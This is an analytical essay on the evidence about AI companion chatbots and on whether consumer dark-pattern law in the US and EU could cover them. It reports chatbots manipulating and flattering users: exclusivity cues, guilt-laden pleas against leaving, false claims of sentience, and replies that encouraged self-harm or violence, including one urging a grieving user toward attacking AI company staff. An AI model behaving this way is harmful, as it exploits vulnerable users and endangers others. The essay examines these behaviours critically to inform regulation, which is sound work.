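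One code covers claims that the chatbot understands or supports the user as nobody else does, so it is close to an exclusivity cue. It applied to 7.7% of chatbot messages in the average participant's log, and 17 of the 19 participants received at least five such messages. The raters confirmed 7 of the 11 labels they checked for this code. If that share holds for all the labels, the rate falls to about 5%. Either rate would exceed the invented rule's limit of 4 cues per 100 messages. But without logs from people who were not harmed, a regulator cannot tell whether 5 per 100 is a warning sign or normal for a friendly chatbot.

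Some messages were dangerous on their own, without any wider pattern. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging the idea in 17% of cases and encouraging it in a third. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company who he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

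The percentages for the two encouragement codes are unreliable because the raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages they checked under each. An output rule would still cover every genuine case. The logs therefore don't rule out that a few terrible messages did much of the damage. The same people received both the terrible messages and the months of flattery, and 19 cases are too few to separate their effects.

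#### The link between romance and long conversations

The study's best-known result is that messages of romantic interest, from either side, go with conversations that last more than twice as long afterwards. The researchers reached it as follows. For every message, they counted how many messages were still to come in that conversation. They also noted how far through the conversation the message came, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Then they fitted this equation, separately for each code:

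log(messages still to come) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The equation uses logarithms, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power b gives a ratio. A ratio of 2 means that a message with the code is followed by twice as many messages as a message without it at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 for chatbots claiming to be sentient.

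The regression can't show that romance keeps people talking, because it controls for relative position. Halfway through any conversation, the number of messages still to come is half the total, so comparing what remains at that point is the same as comparing total lengths. Suppose one conversation runs to 100 messages and another to 1,000, and romance comes up only in the second, because it took a few hundred messages to get there. At their midpoints, 50 and 500 messages remain. The regression would link romance to a tenfold difference even if romance had not prolonged the conversation at all.

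Moore and colleagues allow for this in their abstract, where they say the topics could "promote or result from" heavy use. In their conclusion, they are less careful and say that relational themes promote extremely long conversations. A better test would compare conversations that had all reached, for example, message 50, to see whether those with a romantic message at that point went on longer. Even then, a user's love might explain both the romantic messages and the longer conversation. The experiments on goodbyes are much better evidence that a chatbot's words can prolong a chat.

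The researchers' main recommendation is a rule about individual outputs, and it doesn't depend on the regression. They want general-purpose chatbots not to express romantic or platonic attachment to users or misrepresent their own sentience. This would be simpler to enforce than any rule that counts behavior over time. It would also take away something many people enjoy, and the evidence for doing so comes from 19 people who had bad experiences with it.

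### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

A chatbot that echoes a user's delusions may have no effect on them. Television and radio have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the order of messages to test whether chatbots influence users' delusions or only echo them.

In its model, every delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades by a fixed proportion with each turn. The user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own. The researchers estimated how strong each influence was and how quickly it faded. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user and refitted the model, the fit was far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8.

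The user's influence on the chatbot was initially more than four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it faded faster. It halved in about half a turn, compared with 0.8 of a turn for the chatbot's influence, which became the stronger of the two after roughly two turns. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, halving about every two and a half turns.

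These half-lives are short. With a half-life of two and a half turns, only about 6% of a message's influence is left after ten turns. In this model, a spiral lasts because new delusional messages keep arriving before the effect of the old ones fades. That would support checking long runs of messages within a conversation, but it gives little support for counting over months. However, the model has no term for a slow change in what a person believes, so it could not have detected one.

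The finding that chatbot messages help predict user messages also does not show that they cause them, as the researchers acknowledge. A developing manic episode could shape both how a user steers the chatbot in one turn and what the user writes in the next. The labelling may add to the problem. The language model that judged each message also saw the previous three, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment that varied how a chatbot treats people prone to delusions would settle the matter, but the researchers consider it unethical.

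### Common signals and rarer harm

Few companion users become deluded. Nguyen and colleagues looked for more ordinary problems, using a taxonomy that separates behaviours from their consequences. From earlier research, they drew 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm, ranging from sadness to divorce. Three to five people coded each conversation turn by turn and kept the labels that a majority accepted. The coders had to see a link to the chatbot before they counted a problem as harm, which excluded existing problems that a user merely mentioned.

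At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations, or 63.2%. Yet only 9.8% of users' turns contained one. Harm was visible in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. The five most common behaviours look very different from the three that come closest to isolation and compulsion:

| What the user did | Times | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared their private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treated the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
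| Trusted its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Sought comfort from it | 178 | 16 |
| Deferred to it on emotional judgments | 87 | 13 |
| Claimed that it met their needs as nobody else could | 16 | 5 |
| Said they had no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Returned compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The signs at the top of the table mostly describe what companion apps are for. One user was counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion after asking about its "life as a spy". A safeguard that reacted to any single sign would interrupt nearly two thirds of these conversations. Even if all 12 harmful conversations were among the 72 interrupted, five out of six interruptions would occur in conversations with no visible harm.

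Counting only repeated signs would leave far fewer conversations. Half of the 72 conversations had four coded turns or fewer, while five conversations contained 61% of all the coded turns. This is the best argument in the logs for judging patterns, because the signs are too common for a single instance to mean much, and only a few people show them repeatedly. A regulator would still have to choose between counts and rates. In the median flagged conversation, a quarter of the user's turns had a code, but that was only a few turns. A limit per 100 messages would catch many short, harmless chats unless it also set a minimum length.

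Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that overreliance causes harm. They read the 12 harmful conversations closely and counted which codes appeared together, but did not test whether people with more coded turns were more likely to come to harm. Longer conversations give both behaviours and harms more chances to appear. The two lists also overlap, with "emotional dependence" among the behaviours and "dependency" among the harms, so those two codes should often coincide. Much of the remaining harm was a brief bad experience, as when a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and it asked for his name. The harm could also have led to the overreliance, since in several of the 12 conversations the person had come to the chatbot because a relationship was already failing.

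The 10.5% figure could overstate or understate harm. It includes brief irritation, but it leaves out anything the user did not type, so someone who had stopped seeing friends without mentioning it would count as unharmed.

A more basic difficulty is that these codes describe users, while a rule has to bind operators. One woman came to depend on a chatbot called Lexa, even though it had encouraged her to seek support from other people. A log like hers might justify requiring the operator to notice her dependence and respond, but it shows no misconduct to prohibit.

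Such a duty would need software that recognises the signs. Nguyen and colleagues tested three freely available language models with various prompts. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt performed satisfactorily. Every combination missed the other two, which were compulsive return and saying that one had no need to talk to others. These two are close to what lawmakers worry about most, but six examples of the two combined are too few to tell whether the models could learn to find them. The test samples also contained one true example in every five turns. Real signs are much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false in actual use.

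### Change from week to week

To study how chatbots respond, Chu and colleagues sorted each user turn into one of five states, such as distress over an event, inner distress or a request for help, and each chatbot turn into one of seven kinds of response. They then estimated each chatbot's response policy, the probability that it gives each kind of response to each state.

Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible, then derives the probabilities from those rewards. On conversations held back for testing, it did about as well overall as counting how often each response followed each state, and better where examples were few. A reader can therefore treat the policies as smoothed frequencies, but not as evidence of what a company trained its chatbot to do.

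The chatbots differed most when users expressed inner distress. GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical response, perhaps because its transcripts came from 112 different characters.

Only the GPT-4.1 chats covered a fixed series of weeks, and the chatbot's response policy drifted over that time. The probability that it would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Responses that set a boundary, challenged the user or suggested outside help rose by nearly 4 points a week. Boundary-setting made up 55% of that rise, referrals 37% and challenges only 8%.

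Checks on single messages would miss this, because a reply without a question is acceptable. It is the clearest case in the logs of a chatbot's behaviour changing over weeks, though the chatbot did not become more possessive. Chu and colleagues see the change as gradual disengagement from people in distress, while a lawmaker who wants chatbots to refer users to human help might see part of it as progress. A pattern rule has to specify which direction of change is bad, and here that is open to argument.

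There may also be an innocent explanation. The chatbot received each person's earlier chats as context, so by week four it may have had less to ask. Chu and colleagues found that the mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, which rules out a change in that mix as the cause, but they concede that what people disclosed within each state could have changed. In a comparison they treat as exploratory, they also found that when something had upset people, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of those with worse depression, anxiety and loneliness scores. If that finding holds up, it complicates studies that compare vulnerable users with others, because the same chatbot would be treating the two groups differently.

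Hwang and colleagues surveyed the same participants after each weekly chat and compared their feelings about the plain chatbot with their feelings about their own companions. In week one, attachment to the plain chatbot was only 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap widened to 0.8 in week two and shrank to 0.2 by week four, so attachment did not build steadily. Participants seem to have carried over their habits of relating to a chatbot, been disappointed, and then warmed to the new one.

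The researchers say that most of their 22 measures converged within the month, based on the shape of a curve fitted to four weekly points. Nine measures still differed clearly in week four, and the dates for full convergence, mostly between weeks five and eight, are projections. Only 84 of the 110 participants completed the last week. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, their absence may explain some of the recovery. Still, the study suggests that an experienced companion user can become attached to a new chatbot within a few short chats, before a rule that tracks interactions over months would have much data.

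### Settings, dates and role-play

Donated transcripts usually lack the instructions that define the chatbot's persona. If a Character.AI companion acts jealous, researchers cannot tell from the transcript whether the company wrote that into the character, another user did, or the donor asked for it. Regulators would probably need to know which it was to punish operators for a pattern of behavior, though they could enforce a rule about individual outputs without knowing.

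Many of the records used to study long relationships lack usable dates. In the collection that Nguyen and colleagues began with, only 63 of 130 people had usable timestamps. Half of those 63 had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, although the average was 92 days. Hwang and colleagues report that 139 donors had records covering more than a month, so the longer histories may be the ones without dates. Either way, the headline figures on overreliance describe conversations of very different lengths and do not show how people change over time.

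Role-play is even harder to handle. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, because a character's despair is not the user's. Chu and colleagues kept 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing role-play and very short chats. Some fiction still remained, including an imaginary break-up at the centre of one of the 12 harmful conversations in the overreliance study. But filtering out all fiction would also remove real cases. One of the 19 people in the delusion logs began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

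### A week of Claude conversations

An operator can study conversations on its own service without waiting for volunteers to share them. Sharma and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models read and rated the conversations so that the researchers could work from summaries instead of private chats.

One study of real conversations looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely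 vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

A conversation with the potential for harm did not necessarily cause any. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, users had taken actions they seemed to regret, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some said afterwards, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message do not always come back to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Claude came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

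Distortion of beliefs usually escalated as conversations went on, with the user proposing something, Claude confirming it, and the user building on the confirmation. The other two kinds mostly stayed level. People kept asking for verdicts on a partner or for scripts, but the requests did not become more extreme. A rule triggered only by escalation would therefore miss a lot of steady dependence. This evidence is fairly crude, because Claude judged the trajectories from summaries of groups of similar conversations and did not track each conversation message by message.

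Users did not seem to mind conversations with moderate or severe potential. Among conversations with user feedback, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, much as it did with GPT-4o. The share of these conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether Claude or the people leaving feedback changed.

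The researchers could only analyze each conversation in isolation, because privacy restrictions kept them from linking a user's chats. Earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that emotional conversations are concentrated among a small number of users. The 76 severe cases in every 100,000 conversations might therefore come from 76 people who each had one such conversation, or from a few people who had them repeatedly. A rule based on interaction patterns would treat these two situations differently, but researchers cannot distinguish them by counting separate conversations.

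## What users report, and the case for letting adults choose

Chat logs leave out whatever the user did not type, including most of what happens away from the screen. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, which also reach contented users as well as people who came forward because something had gone wrong. But survey respondents cannot report an influence they have not noticed.

### Who counts as a companion user

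Estimates of companion use depend heavily on what the survey asks. In 2026 the pollster Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that 15,925 people took part and that the researchers used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. People who spend a lot of time online are easier to recruit this way, so the true share may be lower.

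Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants nobody under 18 to use AI companions. They described companions as being like "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and said using ChatGPT as a companion could count. By this definition, 72% of the teenagers had tried one. But only 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice, and 9% treated one as a friend or best friend.

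Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of adult American internet users as "AI companion users". It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Two thirds of this group had used AI for entertainment, and 20% had turned to it when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to the 4% of US adults who use chatbots for companionship in the surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A law with an equally broad definition would cover many people who were only passing the time.

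The same survey, described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, asked 1,000 companion users about conduct that a pattern rule might target. Of these users, 27% said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people. Neither figure is a reliable count of re-engagement prompts or exclusivity cues. Some users may have been thinking of ordinary follow-up questions, and others may have missed actual prompts or cues, as most participants did in the experiment with the animated watchdog.

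### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Many users say chatbots help. In the same survey, 38% agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone", and about three quarters said they often or sometimes felt better after using it. Only 7% said it sometimes made them feel lonely. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. About half found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends.

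Comparisons between people look much worse for chatbots. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

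These findings do not contradict users' reports of feeling better, because lonely people have more reason to try a companion chatbot. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a quarter of the rest start using a companion chatbot, which makes 325 users. Before the chatbot has had any effect, 46% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Now suppose it ends the loneliness of 50 of its 150 lonely users. Users are still lonelier, at 31% against 22%, so a survey taken then would make a helpful product look harmful.

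A third factor could also cause both. The Gallup researchers found that young people with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who lacked all three. A teenager who feels unsafe at home might be lonely and have only a chatbot to confide in. Common Sense Media's comparison also counted every kind of AI, including the summaries above search results, so it is weak evidence about relationships with chatbots.

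None of the three surveys can show the direction of causation, as their researchers acknowledge. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who worked on none of them, told NPR, based on preliminary data, that it may run both ways, with struggling children seeking out AI and AI then making things worse. A survey that followed the same children over time could show whether loneliness or heavy use came first, though a family crisis between two rounds could still cause both. The randomised trials avoid these problems, but the ones that lasted several weeks recruited adults.

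### When a companion changes or disappears

Some users come to care about a particular chatbot. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Users protested that their companions had turned cold, and some described the change as a bereavement. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed that September, some users mourned and others tried to rebuild their companions on rival apps. Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

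OpenAI had earlier withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. Users' grief at losing the model was real despite that flaw, but it does not show that the model was good for them.

Public posts from upset users are a poor guide to how common such reactions are. Surveys have asked wider groups to imagine losing access. Of the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Among the children who used AI in Common Sense Media's survey, 20% expected a month without it to be hard, rising to 42% of daily users. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that when Common Sense Media asked another 1,211 young people which single platform they could not give up, 4% picked ChatGPT.

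Going without AI can be good for people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness in a trial of 625 ChatGPT users. But these users were in a very different position from someone whose AI companion is about to be deleted, because most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and all could return to it afterwards.

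This is a particular problem for pattern rules, which take effect once a pattern has formed. By then the user may be attached enough for a sudden end to hurt. In the invented six-week case, the operator is in breach at the end of week five, after 17 exclusivity cues. If it complies by deleting the persona overnight, a user who has been told for weeks that nobody else understands them also loses the companion.

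A regulator can reduce this harm by specifying what has to stop. The operator could then end the exclusivity cues at once while keeping the companion's name, memories and ordinary warmth. If it had to close the service, it could give notice and let users save their conversations. Even a narrow correction carries some risk, since Replika's users took the loss of one feature as a change in the whole companion. Rules that apply from the first message, such as a ban on possessive persona instructions, largely avoid the problem for new users because they are less attached to the companion.

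Operators may cite users' distress as a reason to leave a product alone. Regulators should take that distress seriously when deciding how fast to act. But if they treated it as a reason never to act, a company could protect a harmful design by getting people attached to it quickly.

### Attachment as an adult's choice

A more basic objection is that adults are entitled to become attached to whatever they like. People give up time, money and other friendships for relationships, and the law mostly doesn't interfere. A woman might tell her husband things she tells nobody else, feel that he understands her better than other people do, and be devastated to lose him. Few people would call her dependent, but researchers often treat the same facts about a user and a chatbot as warning signs.

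Some measures of dependence are open to this criticism. Common Sense Media reports that 29% of young AI users showed at least one sign of "AI dependency". Two of the three signs were feeling that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do and finding homework hard without it. Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance more carefully, but their definition still includes exclusive reliance. Many good marriages are exclusive in some respects, so even this definition needs an argument for why exclusivity is worse with a chatbot.

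Some people would have very little company without a chatbot. One person told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that ill health had left them isolated and that they relied on AI to meet their social needs. A rule that made AI companions colder would hurt this person more than someone with a dozen friends. Attached users are also not necessarily deceived. Another respondent wrote that AI does not care about them but is good at making them feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." The same respondent compared the relationship to friendship.

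The objection is stronger against rules that treat attachment itself as the harm than against rules about what the operator does. People call a husband controlling if he runs down his wife's friends and makes a scene whenever she goes out, however devoted she is to him. A regulator could likewise forbid a chatbot to urge users to drop their friends, without taking a view on how attached those users are to it.

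#### ITIF's narrower measures

In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, says companions let people explore parts of their personality and offer support when no friend is available. ITIF accepts that badly designed companions can flatter users, especially children, into one-sided attachments. But it opposes banning minors from chatbots and imposing vague duties such as a "duty of loyalty". It worries that companies unsure of what such a duty requires will protect themselves by restricting the product for everyone.

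ITIF prefers curbs on virtual rewards that encourage more time online, clear disclosure that the companion is not human, and a role for licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, adds parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide. She advises lawmakers against regulating time limits, perpetuating an "addiction" narrative or scapegoating sycophancy, though she wants parents to be able to set limits for their own children.

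The evidence supports some of ITIF's position. Nobody has shown experimentally that a particular number of minutes is harmful, so ITIF has good reason to resist fixed time limits. Curbs on rewards apply to design features, so an inspector can check them without reading anyone's conversations. Disclosure is a weaker choice because most users already know they are talking to an AI. The case for leaving sycophancy unregulated is weaker still, because a sycophantic chatbot lowered adults' satisfaction with their human relationships in a randomised trial. None of ITIF's measures would catch exclusivity cues that build up when a chatbot has a bland persona and offers no rewards.

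### How far consent reaches

Consent counts for less when people do not notice what is influencing them. Participants in the watchdog experiment seldom flagged flattery, and in the goodbye experiments, hinting at something worth staying for delayed people's departure without putting them off the app. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a design is harmless. Many users have also never chosen the personality they like. Only 16% of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's companion users had customised their chatbot's personality, and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them. Most of the others knew only the operator's default.

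This reply can be applied too broadly. If every unnoticed influence cancelled consent, adults would have consented to very little, since shops choose music that keeps customers browsing and novelists end chapters on cliffhangers. A narrower principle would restrict designs that work against a wish the user has clearly expressed, such as to leave or to see friends. Another test is whether users still accept a design once they know about it. People will differ, as they did when Yun and colleagues revealed their chatbot's hidden strategies. These differences favour settings over bans for milder features. An adult who wants a jealous companion for a romance story could switch one on, and it would stay off for everyone else.

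The emergent vulnerabilities that Teo and colleagues describe weaken consent in another way. Someone might choose a warm companion for fun in January, lose a parent in March and be talking to it for hours every night by April, a situation the original choice did not cover. An operator could ask again after a large change in use, but it would have to ask plainly and outside the persona, because a companion that asks "Do you still want me?" is applying pressure. Some users already have doubts. In the same survey, 20% had asked AI to assess whether they were using AI in a healthy or dependent way, which means relying on the product in question for the assessment.

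None of this shows that a regulator would judge better than the user. An operator learns of a user's bereavement from the conversations, so a rule requiring it to act on bereavements would also require it to monitor conversations for them. Users who want to be left alone could reasonably find that monitoring worse than an attachment to the AI.

### Limits for people with cognitive impairment

Some older people already use chatbots that impose limits on them. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, interviewing 31 directly and relying on doctors or relatives for the other 14. The participants used health assistants, memory-training tools and, in 12 cases, companion chatbots. Some of these products cut off long conversations, suggested a break or told the user to contact family.

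Doctors and relatives particularly valued these interruptions. One physician wanted chatbots to push patients away, fearing that AI would weaken already fragile relationships, though the study did not measure whether that happens. A few patients were content with the interruptions too. One man's doctor had recommended a limited chatbot because he was "quite addicted to the internet", and he joked that the robot pushed him away. But a woman who felt accompanied by her chatbot said she sometimes did not want to stop, and participants did not always welcome being sent elsewhere when the chatbot was easier to reach than other people.

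The limits covered much more than conversation length. One man with mild impairment could not change the time of a reminder until a relative approved the change by face recognition. Across all the protective features, Meng and colleagues found clear tensions for almost all participants with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment. They conclude that protections that help people with severe impairment can needlessly restrict people with mild impairment, and that products should adjust as a person's condition changes.

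A fixed limit for all "vulnerable users" would therefore be too strict for some of them and possibly too weak for others. But adjusting the limit requires someone to assess the user, and the assessor may not share the user's priorities. Doctors or relatives represented all 11 people with severe impairment, so the study contains no first-hand account of how the limits felt to them. Meng and colleagues warn that conflict over limits becomes less visible as impairment progresses, because people lose the ability to recognise a restriction or object to it. A regulator that took a lack of complaints as acceptance would be most likely to make mistakes about the people who depend most on its judgment.

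## Dark-pattern law and its fit to conversation

Consumer law already restricts some designs that work against what a customer has decided to do, such as a cancellation process spread over many pages. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with shops, subscriptions and consent screens in mind, so whether they cover chatbots depends on the exact wording of each legal test.

An adult uses a free companion app every evening for a month. Whenever the user types "goodbye", the chatbot replies with a plea such as "Please don't leave me here on my own", and the user usually stays a little longer before closing the app. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a goodbye added about 80 seconds. At that rate, the user would lose 40 minutes over the month, which is a high estimate because emotional pleas were less effective.

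The relevant questions are whether the user made a commercial decision, whether the plea materially distorted it, whether the user suffered a substantial injury, and whether the user could reasonably have avoided that injury. No single law's test includes all four.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it against both free and paid products.

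Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product.

The nightly plea implies that the chatbot can feel lonely. A user who believes this may stay longer, which is a decision about a product even though no money changes hands. But Oduro reported that many users know what they are talking to, and someone who enjoys the plea as part of a story has not been misled. The FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, so the maker of an app marketed to young teenagers would find it harder to argue that everyone knows the loneliness is pretend. If the plea is deceptive at all, it is deceptive on the first night and repetition adds little, so the deception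 test works much like a rule on individual outputs.

Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency does not have to show that anyone was misled or made a purchase.

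The injury is hard to establish. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, though a small harm to many people can qualify. If a million users each lost 40 minutes, the total would be about 667,000 hours. Courts have given some weight to lost time. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court counted toward the injury the time and trouble people spent recovering money after fraudsters had drawn cheques on their accounts. But those people lost time because of a theft, whereas the chatbot's users spent theirs on a conversation, which some of them enjoyed.

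Emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness. A footnote allows a possible exception for an extreme case with clear, tangible injury, and cites a law against harassing late-night phone calls from debt collectors. A chatbot's pleas to keep talking at bedtime, repeated over a month, somewhat resemble those calls, but the FTC would still need evidence of tangible injury, such as lost sleep that affected the user's health.

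The user could probably also have avoided the harm. Courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect it and the means to escape it. From the second night on, this user knows what will follow "goodbye" and can close the app without typing it. Each further night adds to the injury but also makes it easier to foresee. The FTC could reply that emotional attachment is an obstacle to leaving and that the operator is exploiting it. The experiments on goodbyes lend that argument little support, because their participants had only just started using the chatbot and guilt did not explain why they stayed.

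Weighing the benefits would be the easiest part for the FTC, because an operator could remove the companion's plea and leave the rest of the companion unchanged.

#### Epic Games and Amazon

FTC staff discussed both tests in a 2022 report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. They describe dark patterns as practices that trick or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise have made and that may cause harm. Most of the report concerns disguised advertisements, obstacles to cancelling, buried fees and tricks for obtaining personal data. It also lists nagging and shaming people who decline an offer, which both resemble the plea. But a staff report does not bind a court, and the FTC's two best-known cases were mainly about money.

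In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons had led players to buy items by accident, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. A second settlement included a $275 million penalty under children's privacy law. In that case, the FTC also alleged that Epic had acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, some of whom were then bullied, threatened and harassed by strangers.

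The second case is the better precedent for chatbots because the injury was not financial and the fault lay in a setting rather than in any message Epic wrote. It is still a weak precedent, because Epic settled before any court ruled on the argument and because abusive strangers are a more tangible danger than a chatbot that acts needy.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its paid Prime membership without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Members who wanted to cancel online faced four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process Amazon internally called "Iliad". The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the second law by taking billing details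 before disclosing the terms. Days later, during the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion.

Amazon's cancellation process and the chatbot's nightly plea both delay someone who has already decided to leave, but a Prime member who gave up halfway kept paying, while the chatbot's user loses a minute or so. Nomi's plea to Rauh and colleagues when they said they would unsubscribe is closer to the Amazon case because a subscription was at stake. Even there, an operator could point out that the cancel button was elsewhere and worked normally.

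#### California's definition

California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". If a generated message counts as part of an interface, the definition fits the nightly plea well. It does not require a purchase, an injury or proof of the designer's intent.

But the definition matters only where the privacy law uses it, mainly to decide whether someone has validly consented to a use of their personal data. If the user had opted out of the sale of their data and the chatbot used its plea to talk them back in, their agreement would not count as consent. If the plea only keeps the user talking for another minute, there is no such consent for the law to invalidate.

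### Three European laws

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has the wording that best suits the case. It bars platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It covers decisions of any kind, and a regulator does not need to show injury. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may issue guidelines on practices listed in the article, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made.

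Article 25 covers only online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public at their request. A private chat with a companion therefore falls outside it. An app on which users publish characters for others to talk to might qualify in part, but the DSA exempts small companies from the article. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that Article 25 does not apply to practices that fall under EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Evidence that the plea was an unfair commercial practice would therefore weaken a regulator's case for using Article 25.

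#### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business that deals with consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good faith expected of an honest trader, and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made.

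The directive defines transactional decisions mainly in terms of buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, the term also covers continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, so staying in the chat counts too. The user's goodbye is also unusually good evidence that they would otherwise have left. But most people who kept typing in the goodbye experiments were repeating that they were leaving, so an operator could argue that the chatbot's plea delayed their decision without changing it.

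The directive's ban on aggressive practices is more promising. It covers harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a transactional decision. Authorities must consider the timing and persistence of the conduct, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune. Repeating the conduct thirty nights in a row would therefore strengthen the case, whereas under the American tests repetition adds little or can help either side.

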